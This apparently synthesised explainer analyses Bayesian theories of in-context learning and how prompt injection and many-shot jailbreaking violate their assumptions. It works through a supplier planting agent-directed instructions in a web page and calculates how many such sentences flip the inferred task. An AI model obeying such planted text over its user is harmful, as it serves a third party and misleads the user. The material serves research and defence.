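# Untrusted and injected text in Bayesian accounts of in-context learning

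## In-context learning, agent contexts and prompt injection

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) based on the preceding text, which is called its context. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine those probabilities. The weights stay fixed after training, but the model's behaviour still changes with its context, and this change is called in-context learning. Bayesian accounts explain it as inference, in which the context is evidence about a hidden task and the model's output reflects what that evidence supports.

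Bayesian accounts of in-context learning were developed around short prompts with a single author. Language models now also run as agents, which search the web, read mail, call other programs and act on the results. An agent's context mixes requests from the people it serves with text by strangers, some of whom write to take control of the agent. Machine learning theory and computer security share the question of how a Bayesian account should treat such text and what it would have to represent about the writers.

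### A few-shot example

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives a widely used example. A prompt holds two complete lines, "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", and a third that breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, gave "Polish" the highest probability. The prompt contains no instruction to give a nationality. On its own, the third line could continue with an occupation, a place of birth or a prize, but the two complete lines make a nationality far more probable. Researchers call this a few-shot prompt, where each complete line is a "shot". A zero-shot prompt has no examples.

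The result is more surprising than it looks, because text of this form is rare. A biography typically moves from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and rarely from a nationality to another person's name. Xie and colleagues trace the ability to ordinary documents. To predict the later sentences of a biography, a model must infer the kind of document from the earlier ones, and it can use the same skill on a prompt whose lines share a pattern.

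### Prior, likelihood, posterior and log-odds

Coin flips are the simplest way to illustrate the vocabulary, and Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023) used them to study language models in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*. Suppose a context reads heads, tails, heads, tails, and so on. The sequence came from either a fair coin or a rule that starts with heads and alternates.

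The *prior* is the probability of each hypothesis before any flips. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed flips if a given hypothesis is true. Under the fair coin, every sequence of n flips has likelihood (1/2)ⁿ. Under the rule, the alternating sequence has likelihood 1 and every other sequence 0. The *posterior* is the probability of each hypothesis given the observed flips, which by Bayes' rule is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. The *posterior predictive* is the probability of the next observation, averaged over the hypotheses, weighted by the posterior. If the rule has posterior probability q and predicts heads next, the posterior predictive for heads is q × 1 + (1 − q) × 1/2.

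Often only the comparison between two hypotheses matters. The *likelihood ratio* is the likelihood of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its likelihood under the other. Here it is 2ⁿ in favour of the rule, so it doubles with every flip that fits, while a single flip that does not fit sends it to zero. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), and the logarithm of that quantity is the *log-odds*, which is zero when the two hypotheses are equally probable. In odds, Bayes' rule is a multiplication:

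posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Now take two pieces of evidence, a and b, that are independent given each hypothesis: once the hypothesis is settled, knowing a tells nothing further about b. Then p(a, b | hypothesis) = p(a | hypothesis) × p(b | hypothesis), the likelihood ratio of the pair is the product of the two ratios, and logarithms turn the product into a sum:

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + log LR(a) + log LR(b)

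where LR stands for the likelihood ratio. In the coin example every fitting flip adds log 2. Without independence the last term must be the likelihood ratio of b *given a*, which can be much smaller than b would earn alone. A second newspaper that reprints the first one's story adds little.

### The single-task model

Put tasks in the place of hypotheses, and the Bayesian account of in-context learning fits in one line:

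p(output | context) = Σ p(output | task, context) × p(task | context)

The sum runs over all the tasks that the model might infer. The first factor is each task's prediction of the output, which still depends on the context. For example, if the task is to state a person's nationality, the prediction depends on who the person is. The second factor is the posterior, the probability of each task given the context. The output distribution is the average of the tasks' predictions, weighted by the posterior. The name "single-task model" fits because the account assumes that one hidden task generated the whole context, so every token counts as evidence about that task.

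In the Marie Curie prompt, the candidate tasks might include stating a nationality, stating an occupation and continuing a biography. Both complete lines are much more probable under the nationality task, and their log-likelihood ratios add up, so the posterior shifts towards that task. Xie and colleagues call a task a "concept" and use an integral instead of the sum above. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the prediction becomes optimal as examples accumulate.

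The Bayesian account is appealing partly because the model needs no learning mechanism beyond the one that next-token training already gives it. *TabMosaic* (2026), a paper on generating tables of data, states the underlying argument: a sequence model that maximises likelihood on data from a mixture of hidden tasks will, at its optimum, approximate the posterior predictive for that mixture. The account also does not require a network to work through Bayes' rule each time it reads a prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, calls the inference "amortized", meaning that it is done once, during training, and the trained model reuses the result without an explicit prior.

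Experiments can also test the account's predictions. Xie and colleagues trained small networks on artificial text generated from a known mixture of concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, and in-context learning depended on the training text having hidden concepts behind it. Bigelow and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 whether a sequence of coin flips came from a random process. As a repeating sequence grew longer, the answer changed abruptly from a confident "random" to a confident "non-random". An abrupt change makes sense if one hypothesis overtakes another. Bigelow and colleagues interpreted it as a sign that the model selects the single most probable hypothesis, rather than averaging over all of them as in the equation above, which would produce a more gradual change.

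This evidence concerns the network's outputs and does not show what computation produces them. In both studies, the researchers also built every context from one hidden source. The examples in each of Xie and colleagues' prompts share one concept, and each repeating sequence in Bigelow and colleagues' tests comes from one simple program. The single-task model's success on these contexts gives little reason to expect it to hold for contexts written by several people.

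### What an agent's context holds

A person using a chat application sees separate turns. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the model's input as one continuous string containing the system prompt, the user's messages, tool outputs and the model's own earlier text. Apart from its weights, the model has no other record of what has happened. If the application deletes a turn from the string, the model generates its next output as if that exchange had never taken place.

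An agent lengthens this string in a loop. The model requests a tool, such as a search engine, the application runs the tool and appends the result, and the model continues from the longer string. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) lists feeding output back in this way among the practices that expose applications to attack. After a few rounds, the context may contain all of the following.

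| Part of the context | Who writes it | Usual role tag |
|---|---|---|
| System text: standing instructions, the date, a list of tools | The model's developer and the operator, the business that runs the application | system or developer |
| Requests | The user | user |
| Tool outputs: search results, files, results of calculations | A program, which often passes on other people's text | tool |
| Retrieved pages and documents | Whoever wrote the page | tool, sometimes user |
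| Memory: notes from earlier sessions | The model or the application, often condensing text by others | depends on the application |
| Reasoning | The model | think, or a channel of the assistant role |
| Actions and answers | The model | assistant |

The role tags in the last column are labels that the application puts around each passage. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2024), a document on how OpenAI's models should behave, specifies that the application always sets a message's role and the model never generates it, although the model does generate the content of its own messages. In the published example for OpenAI's harmony format, the model sees each message as a special marker, the name of the role, a second marker that introduces the text, the text itself, and a third marker that closes it. These markers are tokens in the same stream as the words they enclose. Users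 normally cannot add real markers, and a typed imitation can reach the model as ordinary characters.

Developers did not design role tags as a security boundary. Ye and colleagues recount that in 2020 people typed "User:" and "Assistant:" into their prompts by hand, because GPT-3 might otherwise answer a question with another question. In 2022, ChatGPT began adding these labels automatically. Developers later added tags for tools and reasoning as engineering needs arose, then trained models to treat user text as instructions and tool text as information. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* acknowledges that instructions from different sources can conflict, so the company also ranks the sources in an instruction hierarchy.

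A tag records the channel through which a passage arrived, not who wrote it. According to OpenAI's guide to the harmony format, a tool message has the tool's name as its role, so the tag on a fetched web page identifies the browser but not the page's author. The user tag is also ambiguous, because OpenAI's 2024 document describes the role as one for end users' input or as a catch-all for data that the developer wants to supply. An article that a developer pasted into a user message would carry the same tag as the user's own words.

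### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that should serve only as data, so that the model follows them. NIST attributes the weakness to data and instructions reaching the model through the same channel, and compares it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text entered into a form runs as a database command.

In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker is the user. For example, a translation application might give the model the operator's instruction followed by the user's text. The injection succeeds if the user types an order and the model carries it out instead of translating it. In *indirect* prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who controls something the model will later read, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. The attacker doesn't need to use the application, and NIST points out that the user is often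 the one harmed.

Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce output that its developer has tried to prevent. Definitions vary, which has caused a good deal of confusion. An earlier entry in the security organisation OWASP's list of risks to language-model applications, *LLM01*, treated direct prompt injection and jailbreaking as the same thing. Its successor, *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, makes jailbreaking one form of prompt injection and also counts a user's accidental triggering of unexpected behaviour as injection. Blue41's *Prompt Injection 101* treats jailbreaking as a goal and injection as a method that can serve that goal or others, such as data theft.

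Simon Willison, the programmer who popularised the term "prompt injection" in 2022, has objected to conflating it with jailbreaking, including in a post titled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing" (Willison, 2024). By his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into a model. An attack on an application counts as prompt injection only if it joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt.

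Willison's distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injection is the useful one for a theory of inference from context. A jailbreak can involve a single writer, whose request is the problem. An injection needs at least two writers of unequal authority, and the injected request may be harmless in itself. An agent that recommends a product because its user wants a recommendation is doing its job, but the same recommendation is a failure if it comes from the seller's instructions.

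### The supplier's web page

The analysis that follows uses the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise the web page of a supplier they may buy from. The agent fetches the page, and the application appends it to the context under a tool tag. Most of the page is ordinary commercial text about products, delivery terms and service quality, but the supplier has also inserted sentences telling AI agents to recommend the supplier. The agent then writes its answer.

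This is indirect prompt injection, not a jailbreak, because no safety rule forbids praising a supplier. The operator wrote the system text, the user wrote the request, and the supplier wrote everything on the page. The model does what the user asked if it describes the products and terms. It still does so if it also warns that the page contains instructions for AI agents, which a buyer may well want to know about a prospective supplier. If the model recommends the supplier because of those instructions, it is following the supplier's request rather than the user's.

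The page's ordinary claims can mislead the user even if the agent ignores every instruction on the page. For example, the supplier profits if readers believe its service is excellent, and the agent could repeat that claim as established fact.

In the single-task model, all of this text is evidence about one unknown, the task. The user's request suggests that the task is to summarise the page, and the planted sentences suggest that it is to recommend the supplier. Both affect p(task | context), and the equation has no variable for who wrote them.

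## What the single-task model assumes and how injected text breaks it

Xie and colleagues' proof that predictions become optimal as examples accumulate depends on several assumptions. These are reasonable for a few-shot prompt that one person writes in good faith, but a supplier who plants sentences in a web page violates at least four of them. The same process of accumulating evidence can then lead the model to the supplier's task instead of the user's.

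### How documents and prompts arise

Xie and colleagues generate text with hidden Markov models, which move at random through a set of hidden states. Each state emits a visible token, and the next state depends only on the current one. In a biography, the states might be "name", "nationality" and "occupation", and the tokens would be the words. A task, written θ, sets the probability of moving from one state to another.

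To produce a training document, the process draws one task from a prior p(θ) and then generates every token under that task. The training text as a whole is a mixture of hidden Markov models:

p(document) = Σ p(document | θ) × p(θ)

The sum runs over all tasks. Xie and colleagues assume that the trained language model fits this distribution exactly. They can then work out its predictions from Bayes' rule without looking inside the network.

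A prompt consists of n examples and a test input, all generated under the same task, θ*. Each example has k tokens. The last token is the output ("German"), and the rest are the input ("Albert Einstein was"). For each example, the process draws a fresh start state and then runs the hidden Markov model under θ*. A delimiter such as a line break separates the examples.

The joins between examples are so rare in ordinary documents that a prompt is improbable text even under the right task. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the classical result on how a posterior concentrates, typically assumes that the observations are independent or come from the model's own distribution. Neither is true of a prompt, so Xie and colleagues had to show that the evidence inside the examples outweighs the noise from the joins.

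### When the posterior settles on the right task

The central quantity in the proof compares a rival task θ with the true one:

r_n(θ) = (1/n) × log [ p(prompt | θ) / p(prompt | θ*) ]

Here r_n(θ) is the log-likelihood ratio per example. By Bayes' rule, the posterior weight of θ is proportional to p(θ) × exp(n × r_n(θ)). For θ* itself, r_n is zero, so the exponential stays at 1. If r_n approaches a negative number for a rival θ, the exponential shrinks towards zero. At r_n = −0.5, it is about 0.00005 after 20 examples. Once the weights of all rivals have shrunk close to zero, the prediction depends almost entirely on θ*.

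What remains is to show that r_n is negative for every rival. Delimiters help, because a delimiter token reveals that the process is in one of a few delimiter states, and earlier examples can affect the next one only through that state. Up to a bounded error per example, the probability of the prompt is then the product of the probabilities of its examples, and r_n is an average of separate log-likelihood ratios. As n grows, r_n ends up below

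−Σ KL_j(θ* ‖ θ) + ε_start + ε_delim

where the sum runs over the k tokens of an example. KL_j is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence that the jth token provides for θ* against θ. The two error terms cover the mismatch between prompts and training documents, at the start of each example and at each delimiter. The bound is negative if, for every rival θ,

Σ KL_j(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

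Xie and colleagues call this the distinguishability condition. If it and their assumptions hold, the model's most probable output converges to the right one as examples accumulate, and its error rate falls to the lowest any predictor could reach.

Longer examples make the condition easier to meet, since each extra token adds to the left side while the right side stays the same. Input tokens count as evidence, as do output tokens. A rival too similar to θ* to satisfy the condition also predicts similar outputs, and Xie and colleagues show that, under further conditions, the extra error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k.

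### The GINC experiments

Xie and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial text dataset called GINC (Generative In-Context learning). It has five tasks and 1,000 training documents, with about 10 million tokens in total. With 64 examples of ten tokens each and a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a 4-layer transformer reached 60% accuracy and a 16-layer one 85%. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, reached 96%.

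In-context learning failed when the training text came from only one task, when that text contained every possible transition at random, and when the prompts came from tasks outside the training set. Rearranging the same four examples also changed accuracy by 10 to 40%. Order should matter little if examples contribute roughly independent evidence, as in the proof, so even these small networks only partly matched the theory.

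### All examples share one task

In r_n, a single θ has to account for every example. The more recent *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) keeps this structure. Its posterior is proportional to a prior p(Z) times the product of p(yᵢ | xᵢ, Z) over all examples, with one hidden variable Z throughout. It also points out that a network learns the balance between prior and evidence from its training tasks, so users cannot adjust it directly, and argues for an extra control. But such a control would not separate one writer's text from another's.

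A model of the supplier's page needs at least two hidden variables, one for what the user wants and one for what the supplier wants. A model with only one has to treat what the supplier wants as evidence about what the user wants.

### Examples come from the task by chance

r_n converges by the law of large numbers. Each example is an independent draw under θ*, so a few may favour a rival, but the average favours θ*. An attacker chooses sentences that favour the task they want, rather than drawing them at random.

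A short calculation shows the effect. Suppose that a share s of the passages is planted. On average, each genuine passage favours the user's task by a log-likelihood ratio of a, and each planted passage favours the attacker's task by b. Then, for the attacker's task,

r_n = s × b − (1 − s) × a

This becomes positive once s exceeds a/(a + b). If each genuine passage favours the user's task by a factor of two and each planted passage favours the attacker's by a factor of four, planted text must make up more than a third of the total. If the genuine text is neutral between the tasks, a is zero, and any share of planted text, however small, is enough in a long enough context because it only has to outweigh the prior. The delivery terms on the supplier's page are close to neutral, since they would appear whether the task was to summarise the page or to recommend the supplier.

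Robust statistics has models in which somebody chooses part of the data. *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* (2020) uses one such model, Huber contamination, for a learner that makes a series of decisions. In each round, a biased coin determines whether the feedback is genuine. If it isn't, an adversary who has seen everything so far may substitute any value. This is much closer to prompt injection than independent sampling is, but the coin still limits the corrupted share, whereas someone writing a web page can decide how much text to include.

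### The true task is one that the model can represent

Xie and colleagues assume that θ* belongs to the family of tasks that generated the training documents. If every task in that family describes a document with a single purpose, none fits the supplier example.

Bayes' rule still produces a posterior when every hypothesis is wrong. With enough data, the posterior generally concentrates on the hypothesis closest to the true distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the model may become very confident in a task nobody set. Xie and colleagues leave this case to future work, but the failure of models trained on GINC to handle unseen tasks suggests that small networks handle it badly.

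The single-task model has a reasonable defence. Real training text includes forum threads, forwarded emails and articles full of quotations, so a large model's family could contain a task such as "summarise a page that includes instructions for AI agents". Planted sentences are as probable under that task as under "recommend the supplier", so they would no longer favour the recommendation. The equation then still holds, but only because θ now includes the information about who wrote what. A theory would still have to explain how the model represents that information and infers it from the context.

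### Delimiters favour no task

Xie and colleagues mention that an adversarial delimiter "could look like part of the input x". They exclude this case by assuming that no delimiter is much more likely under one task than under another. They also assume that only delimiter states can emit the delimiter token, so it always marks a real boundary.

Role tags satisfy the second requirement as long as the application prevents outsiders from inserting the real markers. But in the supplier example, the boundary that matters is inside a single tool message, between the ordinary commercial text and the planted sentences. The supplier controls that boundary and can mark it with a heading or a line break, or leave it unmarked.

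The theory puts a price on biased delimiters:

ε_delim = 2 log(c₂/c₁) + log(c₄/c₃)

Here c₁ is the lowest probability of moving to a delimiter state under θ*, and c₂ is the highest under any rival. The constants c₃ and c₄ bound the probability that a text starts in a delimiter state. If c₂ is ten times c₁, and c₃ equals c₄, then ε_delim is 2 log 10, or about 4.6. An average example must then favour θ* by a factor of more than 100 to meet the distinguishability condition, even before counting ε_start. Adding examples does not help, because each one brings another delimiter. If the evidence is weaker than that, the guarantee no longer holds, although the model may still infer the right task.

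### Ten planted sentences

Suppose, for illustration, that the single-task model allows only two tasks, "summarise" and "recommend". After the system text and the user's request, the odds are a million to one in favour of "summarise". The supplier's page contains planted sentences, each four times as likely if the task is "recommend" as if it is "summarise". The rest of the page favours neither task. If the planted sentences are independent given the task, their likelihood ratios multiply.

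| Planted sentences | Combined ratio for "recommend" | Odds of "summarise" to "recommend" | Probability of "recommend" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000,000 to 1 | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 977 to 1 | 0.1% |
| 8 | 65,536 | 15 to 1 | 6% |
| 9 | 262,144 | 3.8 to 1 | 21% |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 0.95 to 1 | 51% |
| 11 | 4,194,304 | 0.24 to 1 | 81% |
| 12 | 16,777,216 | 0.06 to 1 | 94% |

Ten planted sentences bring the odds almost exactly to even, since 4¹⁰ is about 1.05 million. The probability of "recommend" stays low for the first eight, so somebody testing the agent with only a few might conclude that it was safe. But the log-odds in favour of "summarise" start at 13.8 and fall steadily, by 1.39 with each sentence.

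A stronger prior adds little protection. If the developer raised the odds to a billion to one, the supplier would need 15 sentences instead of 10. The number of sentences needed grows with the logarithm of the prior odds, and the supplier can add sentences with almost no effort.

The calculation assumes independence, which is doubtful. Xie and colleagues tested repetition on GPT-3 with LAMBADA, a benchmark in which the model completes a passage. Accuracy was 69.8% with five examples, 69.6% with the same five shown twice, and 71.4% with ten different examples. A supplier who pasted one sentence ten times might therefore gain less than the table suggests. Researchers have separately measured whether real models add up evidence at a steady rate, using prompts that contain many examples of an unwanted behaviour.

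The deeper problem is the ratio of four, which implies that planted sentences appear more often when the task is "recommend". But the supplier wrote the page before the user asked for anything, so the sentences would be there whatever the user wanted. A model that represented the supplier as a separate source could assign the sentences a ratio close to one.

### Random outliers in small transformers

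Researchers cannot directly observe the posterior over tasks in a large language model, but they can train small transformers on artificial problems with known answers and then corrupt some of the examples in the context. They usually use linear regression, where each task is a hidden list of weights w and each example pairs an input x with the output w·x. The network receives several examples and predicts the output for a new input, called the query.

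Trained transformers cope fairly well with random errors. *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels* (2024) used 20-dimensional inputs and added noise to the outputs of some examples, turning them into outliers. As the noise or the number of outliers grew, the transformer's predictions remained more stable than the baseline models'.

*Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* (2024) added outliers during training. In one version, a dummy pair replaced each example with a probability of 90%, and at test time one clean example followed every nine dummies. The dummy was always the same pair of vectors, so the network could learn to ignore a fixed pattern. In another version, confounders built from directions orthogonal to w replaced half the examples. Neither version includes an opponent who changes the outliers after seeing how the network responds.

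### Chosen corruption in linear regression

Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) tested such an opponent in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*. Their contexts held 40 noise-free examples with 20-dimensional inputs. An attacker with full access to the network altered a few examples to make it predict a particular wrong number for an untouched query. This resembles indirect prompt injection, where the user's question is genuine but an attacker has tampered with the surrounding material.

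They first analysed a transformer with a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the usual mechanism. After training, its prediction from M examples is

ŷ = (1/M) × Σ yᵢ xᵢᵀ W x_query

where W is a matrix learned in training. The prediction is an average in which no example's contribution has a limit. Anwar and colleagues proved that altering one example is enough to produce any output the attacker chooses, at every stage of training. An ordinary mean has the same weakness, because one extreme value can move it anywhere. Xie and colleagues' model is less fragile in this respect. They assume a minimum probability for every example under θ*, which limits how strongly any one example can count against the true task.

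Larger networks were also vulnerable. In an 8-layer GPT-2-style transformer, altering the input of one example usually brought the prediction close to the attacker's target. Attacks that altered only the outputs generally had to change several examples.

In Bayesian terms, this clearly violates the assumption that the true task lies in the model's family. Forty noise-free examples determine 20 weights exactly. After almost any alteration to one of them, no set of weights fits all forty, so every task has a likelihood of zero. A statistician who suspected tampering would see that 39 examples agree and discard the other. Anwar and colleagues attribute the linear transformer's weakness to its inability to do this. *From Approximation to Emergence* observes that a model trained on many noisy linear tasks can learn how much to trust its examples. In the standard version of that problem, though,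 one noise level applies to all the examples, and nothing marks a particular one as suspect.

Adversarial training, in which the network trains on altered contexts, helped considerably. Networks trained against three altered examples also resisted attacks that altered seven. Adding 100,000 steps of adversarial training to an ordinary network worked about as well as 500,000 steps from scratch. Accuracy on clean contexts fell very slightly when training targeted altered inputs and moderately when it targeted altered outputs. Training against one kind of alteration gave only modest protection against the other. Anwar and colleagues warn against reading too much into results on such a simple problem.

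Longer contexts helped if the attacker altered a fixed number of examples, but made almost no difference if the attacker altered a fixed proportion. This matches the formula above, where the sign of r_n depends on the planted share and not on the length of the context. An agent can therefore dilute one hostile page by reading more pages, but this doesn't help if the same fraction of every batch is hostile.

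Anwar and colleagues also tried attacks designed for one network on others. The attacks often worked between small networks but transferred poorly between larger ones, even when those differed only in the random numbers used to start training. Attacks also transferred poorly between transformers and ordinary least squares, the textbook method earlier researchers thought these networks had learned. Networks that perform equally well on clean contexts can evidently use different procedures, and the differences only show up on corrupted contexts. A model's agreement with Bayes' rule on clean prompts is therefore weak evidence of how it will handle injected text.

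### True but misleading examples in linear classification

An attacker can change a model's answer without putting anything false in the context. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*. GPT-2 correctly gave tennis as Rafael Nadal's best sport. Li and colleagues then repeated a true statement before the question, that he is not good at basketball. The answer changed to basketball after two repetitions in the 12-layer version, eight in the 24-layer version and eleven in the 36-layer version. Repetition clearly had an effect here, unlike in Xie and colleagues' test on GPT-3, although the two experiments measured different things.

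To explain the result, Li and colleagues studied a problem in which a network assigns points to one of two classes separated by a boundary. During training, the hidden boundaries vary around a typical one, which the network memorises and can use as a prior. During testing, every example in the context is a copy of one point that lies next to the query but just across the boundary. The point is labelled correctly, but its label is the wrong answer for the query. The attack leaves the task unchanged and violates only the assumption that examples are drawn at random. Because every label is correct, a filter that removed false statements would not remove any of the examples.

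As the copies accumulated, the accuracy of the trained linear transformers fell to 50%, which is what random guessing would achieve. Li and colleagues derived an upper bound on the error rate:

error ≤ A − B × (1 − C × Nd/(nL))^L

N is the number of misleading examples, d the dimension of the inputs, n the number of examples per context in training and L the number of layers. A and B are positive constants, and C stands for further constants and logarithmic factors. The bound rises with N and falls with n and L. In their explanation, each layer acts as one step of gradient descent on the examples in the context. A deeper network, or one trained on longer contexts, learns to take smaller steps, so misleading examples move it less far from what it has memorised.

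In this formula, adding depth helps only up to a limit. As L grows, the bracketed expression raised to the power L approaches exp(−C × Nd/n), which still falls as N increases. The benefit of longer training contexts has no such limit, because they reduce the magnitude of the exponent.

Anwar and colleagues found no consistent benefit from depth in linear regression. Their problem and architectures differ from those of Li and colleagues, and so does their attack. Li and colleagues gave networks of every depth the same kind of misleading example, while Anwar and colleagues adapted the alterations to each network. A fixed set of misleading examples is easier to resist than an attack that adapts, so a deeper model that withstands the first may still fail against the second.

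### Adversarial training on Gaussian mixtures

A third line of work alters the query and leaves the context clean. It shows whether better Bayesian inference would also improve robustness, though it does not test injected text directly. In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, Kumano (2026) considers two classes of points, each following a Gaussian distribution, and an attacker who can shift the query by a limited distance.

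For clean queries, the best classifier weights the features by Σ⁻¹μ, where μ is the mean and Σ the covariance of the data. Against the attacker, the best weights are (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where I is the identity matrix and τ grows with the distance the attacker may shift the query. Kumano proved that ordinary training leads to the first classifier, and that the resulting gap in robustness persists even with unlimited training tasks and unlimited examples in the context. The only exception is data simple enough for the two classifiers to coincide. A perfect Bayesian predictor for clean data can therefore predict poorly under attack.

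In theory, adversarial training closes this gap if the network has enough layers for the complexity of the data. In experiments on artificial data, an adversarially trained 10-layer network came close to the best possible error rate under attack, and a 2-layer one did nearly as well. A 10-layer network with ordinary training had a much higher error rate. Kumano also cites 2025 work by Fu and colleagues that did corrupt the context. In that work, training against short adversarial suffixes improved resistance to longer ones.

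Kumano trained 6-layer transformers and tested them on distinguishing pairs of real-image classes they had not seen in training. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 28% to 53% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 77% to 67%. On Caltech-256, accuracy under attack rose from 24% to 62%, and clean accuracy fell from 78% to 75%. Robust prediction also needs longer prompts. One example can be enough to come within a fixed distance of the best possible error rate on clean queries, but the number needed to come equally close on altered queries grows with the square root of the number of features.

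## Many-shot jailbreaking as accumulated evidence

The calculation with ten planted sentences assumed that a model adds up evidence at a steady rate. Many-shot jailbreaking offers a way to test that assumption on real models. *Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Anil et al., 2024) showed that hundreds of in-context examples of an unwanted behaviour can bring it out in models trained to avoid it, and that the effect follows a power law in the number of examples. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* reports the same kind of power law for harmless tasks, which suggests that the jailbreak is ordinary in-context learning applied to an unwanted task. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the power law on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

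A power law summarises the measurements but has no term for the behaviour's probability before the first example. Bayes' rule includes this prior probability and leads to a different curve.

### The Bayesian scaling law

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues derived that curve in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024). The simplest version has two tasks, an unwanted one ("bad") and everything else ("good"), with prior probabilities ρ_bad and ρ_good. An example of the unwanted behaviour has probability P_bad under the bad task and P_good under the good task.

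By Bayes' rule, the weights of the two tasks after n examples are proportional to ρ_bad × P_bad^n and ρ_good × P_good^n. The probability that the model continues the pattern is the average of P_bad and P_good under these weights:

p(next example) = [ρ_bad × P_bad^(n+1) + ρ_good × P_good^(n+1)] / [ρ_bad × P_bad^n + ρ_good × P_good^n]

Real models read token by token, and some examples are more informative than others. Arora and colleagues therefore replace n with Kn, where K is an efficiency coefficient that they fit to the data. If K is 0.5, two examples count as one. The odds of the bad task are then

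odds = (ρ_bad / ρ_good) × (P_bad / P_good)^(Kn)

and it overtakes the good task after

n* = log(ρ_good / ρ_bad) / [K × log(P_bad / P_good)]

examples. Suppose that P_bad is 0.8, P_good is 0.2, K is 1 and the prior of the bad task is one in a million. The model continues the pattern with a probability of 20.1% after five examples, 51% after ten and 79.9% after fifteen. As with the ten planted sentences, almost all of the visible change happens in the middle.

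### What a lower prior buys

Safety training can make an unwanted behaviour very rare in ordinary use, but the prior appears only as a logarithm in the formula for n*. The table gives the approximate number of examples at which the bad task overtakes the good one when K is 1.

| Prior of the bad task | Likelihood ratio of 4 | Likelihood ratio of 2 | Likelihood ratio of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 5 | 10 | 72 |
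| 1 in a million | 10 | 20 | 145 |
| 1 in a trillion | 20 | 40 | 290 |

At a likelihood ratio of 4, making the behaviour a million times rarer means the attacker needs ten more examples. Reducing the ratio is more effective. Lowering it from 4 to 2 doubles the number of examples needed at every prior, and at a ratio of 1 no number is enough. A developer who expects long hostile contexts should therefore focus more on weakening the effect of each example than on making the behaviour rarer at the start.

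The derivation treats all n examples as identical but gives each one full weight. Arora and colleagues accept this simplification because they are modelling an average curve. However, it fits poorly with Xie and colleagues' test on GPT-3, where showing the same five examples twice did not improve accuracy.

### Small models before and after fine-tuning

Arora and colleagues first tested the law on GPT-2-style networks with 1 to 16 layers, trained on GINC text drawn equally from five tasks. They trained all the networks with about the same amount of computation because they had found that the smaller ones stayed undertrained in Xie and colleagues' setup. Only networks with at least three layers learned in context.

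Because the true prior was known, the fitted one could be checked against it. The true prior was equal across the five tasks, and the fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal too. K generally rose with the length of the examples, which agrees with Xie and colleagues' point that longer examples carry more evidence.

The next experiment suppressed four of the five tasks to see how the fitted law changed. In supervised fine-tuning, the networks continued training on text from the favoured task alone. Small amounts of this training strongly changed the prior but not the networks' knowledge of each task. Past a certain amount of data, the prior jumped to the favoured task, and larger networks needed more data to reach that point.

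Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, had a broader effect, changing the per-example probabilities of all five tasks and lowering even that of the favoured one. Post-training can evidently change the likelihood as well as the prior, but in this experiment it also weakened the behaviour it was supposed to protect.

### How well the law fits

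Arora and colleagues compared their law with three curves that have no Bayesian derivation: the power law and a bounded version of it, both from Anil et al., and a logistic curve in the logarithm of n. The bounded version also levels off when there are few examples. The table gives each curve's typical error as a fraction of the average measured probability, so lower is better.

| Test | Bayesian | Power law | Bounded power law | Logistic |
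|---|---|---|---|---|
| GINC, fit to the whole curve | 0.0279 | 0.0274 | 0.0272 | 0.0268 |
| GINC, first 5% used to predict the rest | 0.0493 | 0.0621 | 0.1138 | 0.0814 |
| GINC after supervised fine-tuning | 0.0704 | 0.0695 | 0.0687 | 0.0684 |
| GINC after DPO | 0.0852 | 0.0847 | 0.0839 | 0.0834 |
| Seven instruction-tuned models, average | 0.1628 | 0.1675 | 0.1637 | 0.1599 |

The Bayesian law is the most accurate only when predicting the rest of the curve from its start, which is useful for estimating the effect of a few hundred examples from just a few. But this result depends on a simplification in which tasks share some parameters. Without it, the Bayesian law had an error of 0.1820 on the same test, worse than any of the alternatives.

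The last row covers Gemma models from Google and Llama models from Meta, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The researchers built 50 many-shot prompts for each model and dataset. The datasets included reasoning questions, personality questionnaires about traits such as narcissism, and harmful requests that safety-trained models should refuse. The four curves fit these results about equally well, and most differences were not statistically significant. The logistic curve had a lower error than the Bayesian law on all seven models. The Bayesian law's small lead over the bounded power law comes entirely from Gemma 7B.

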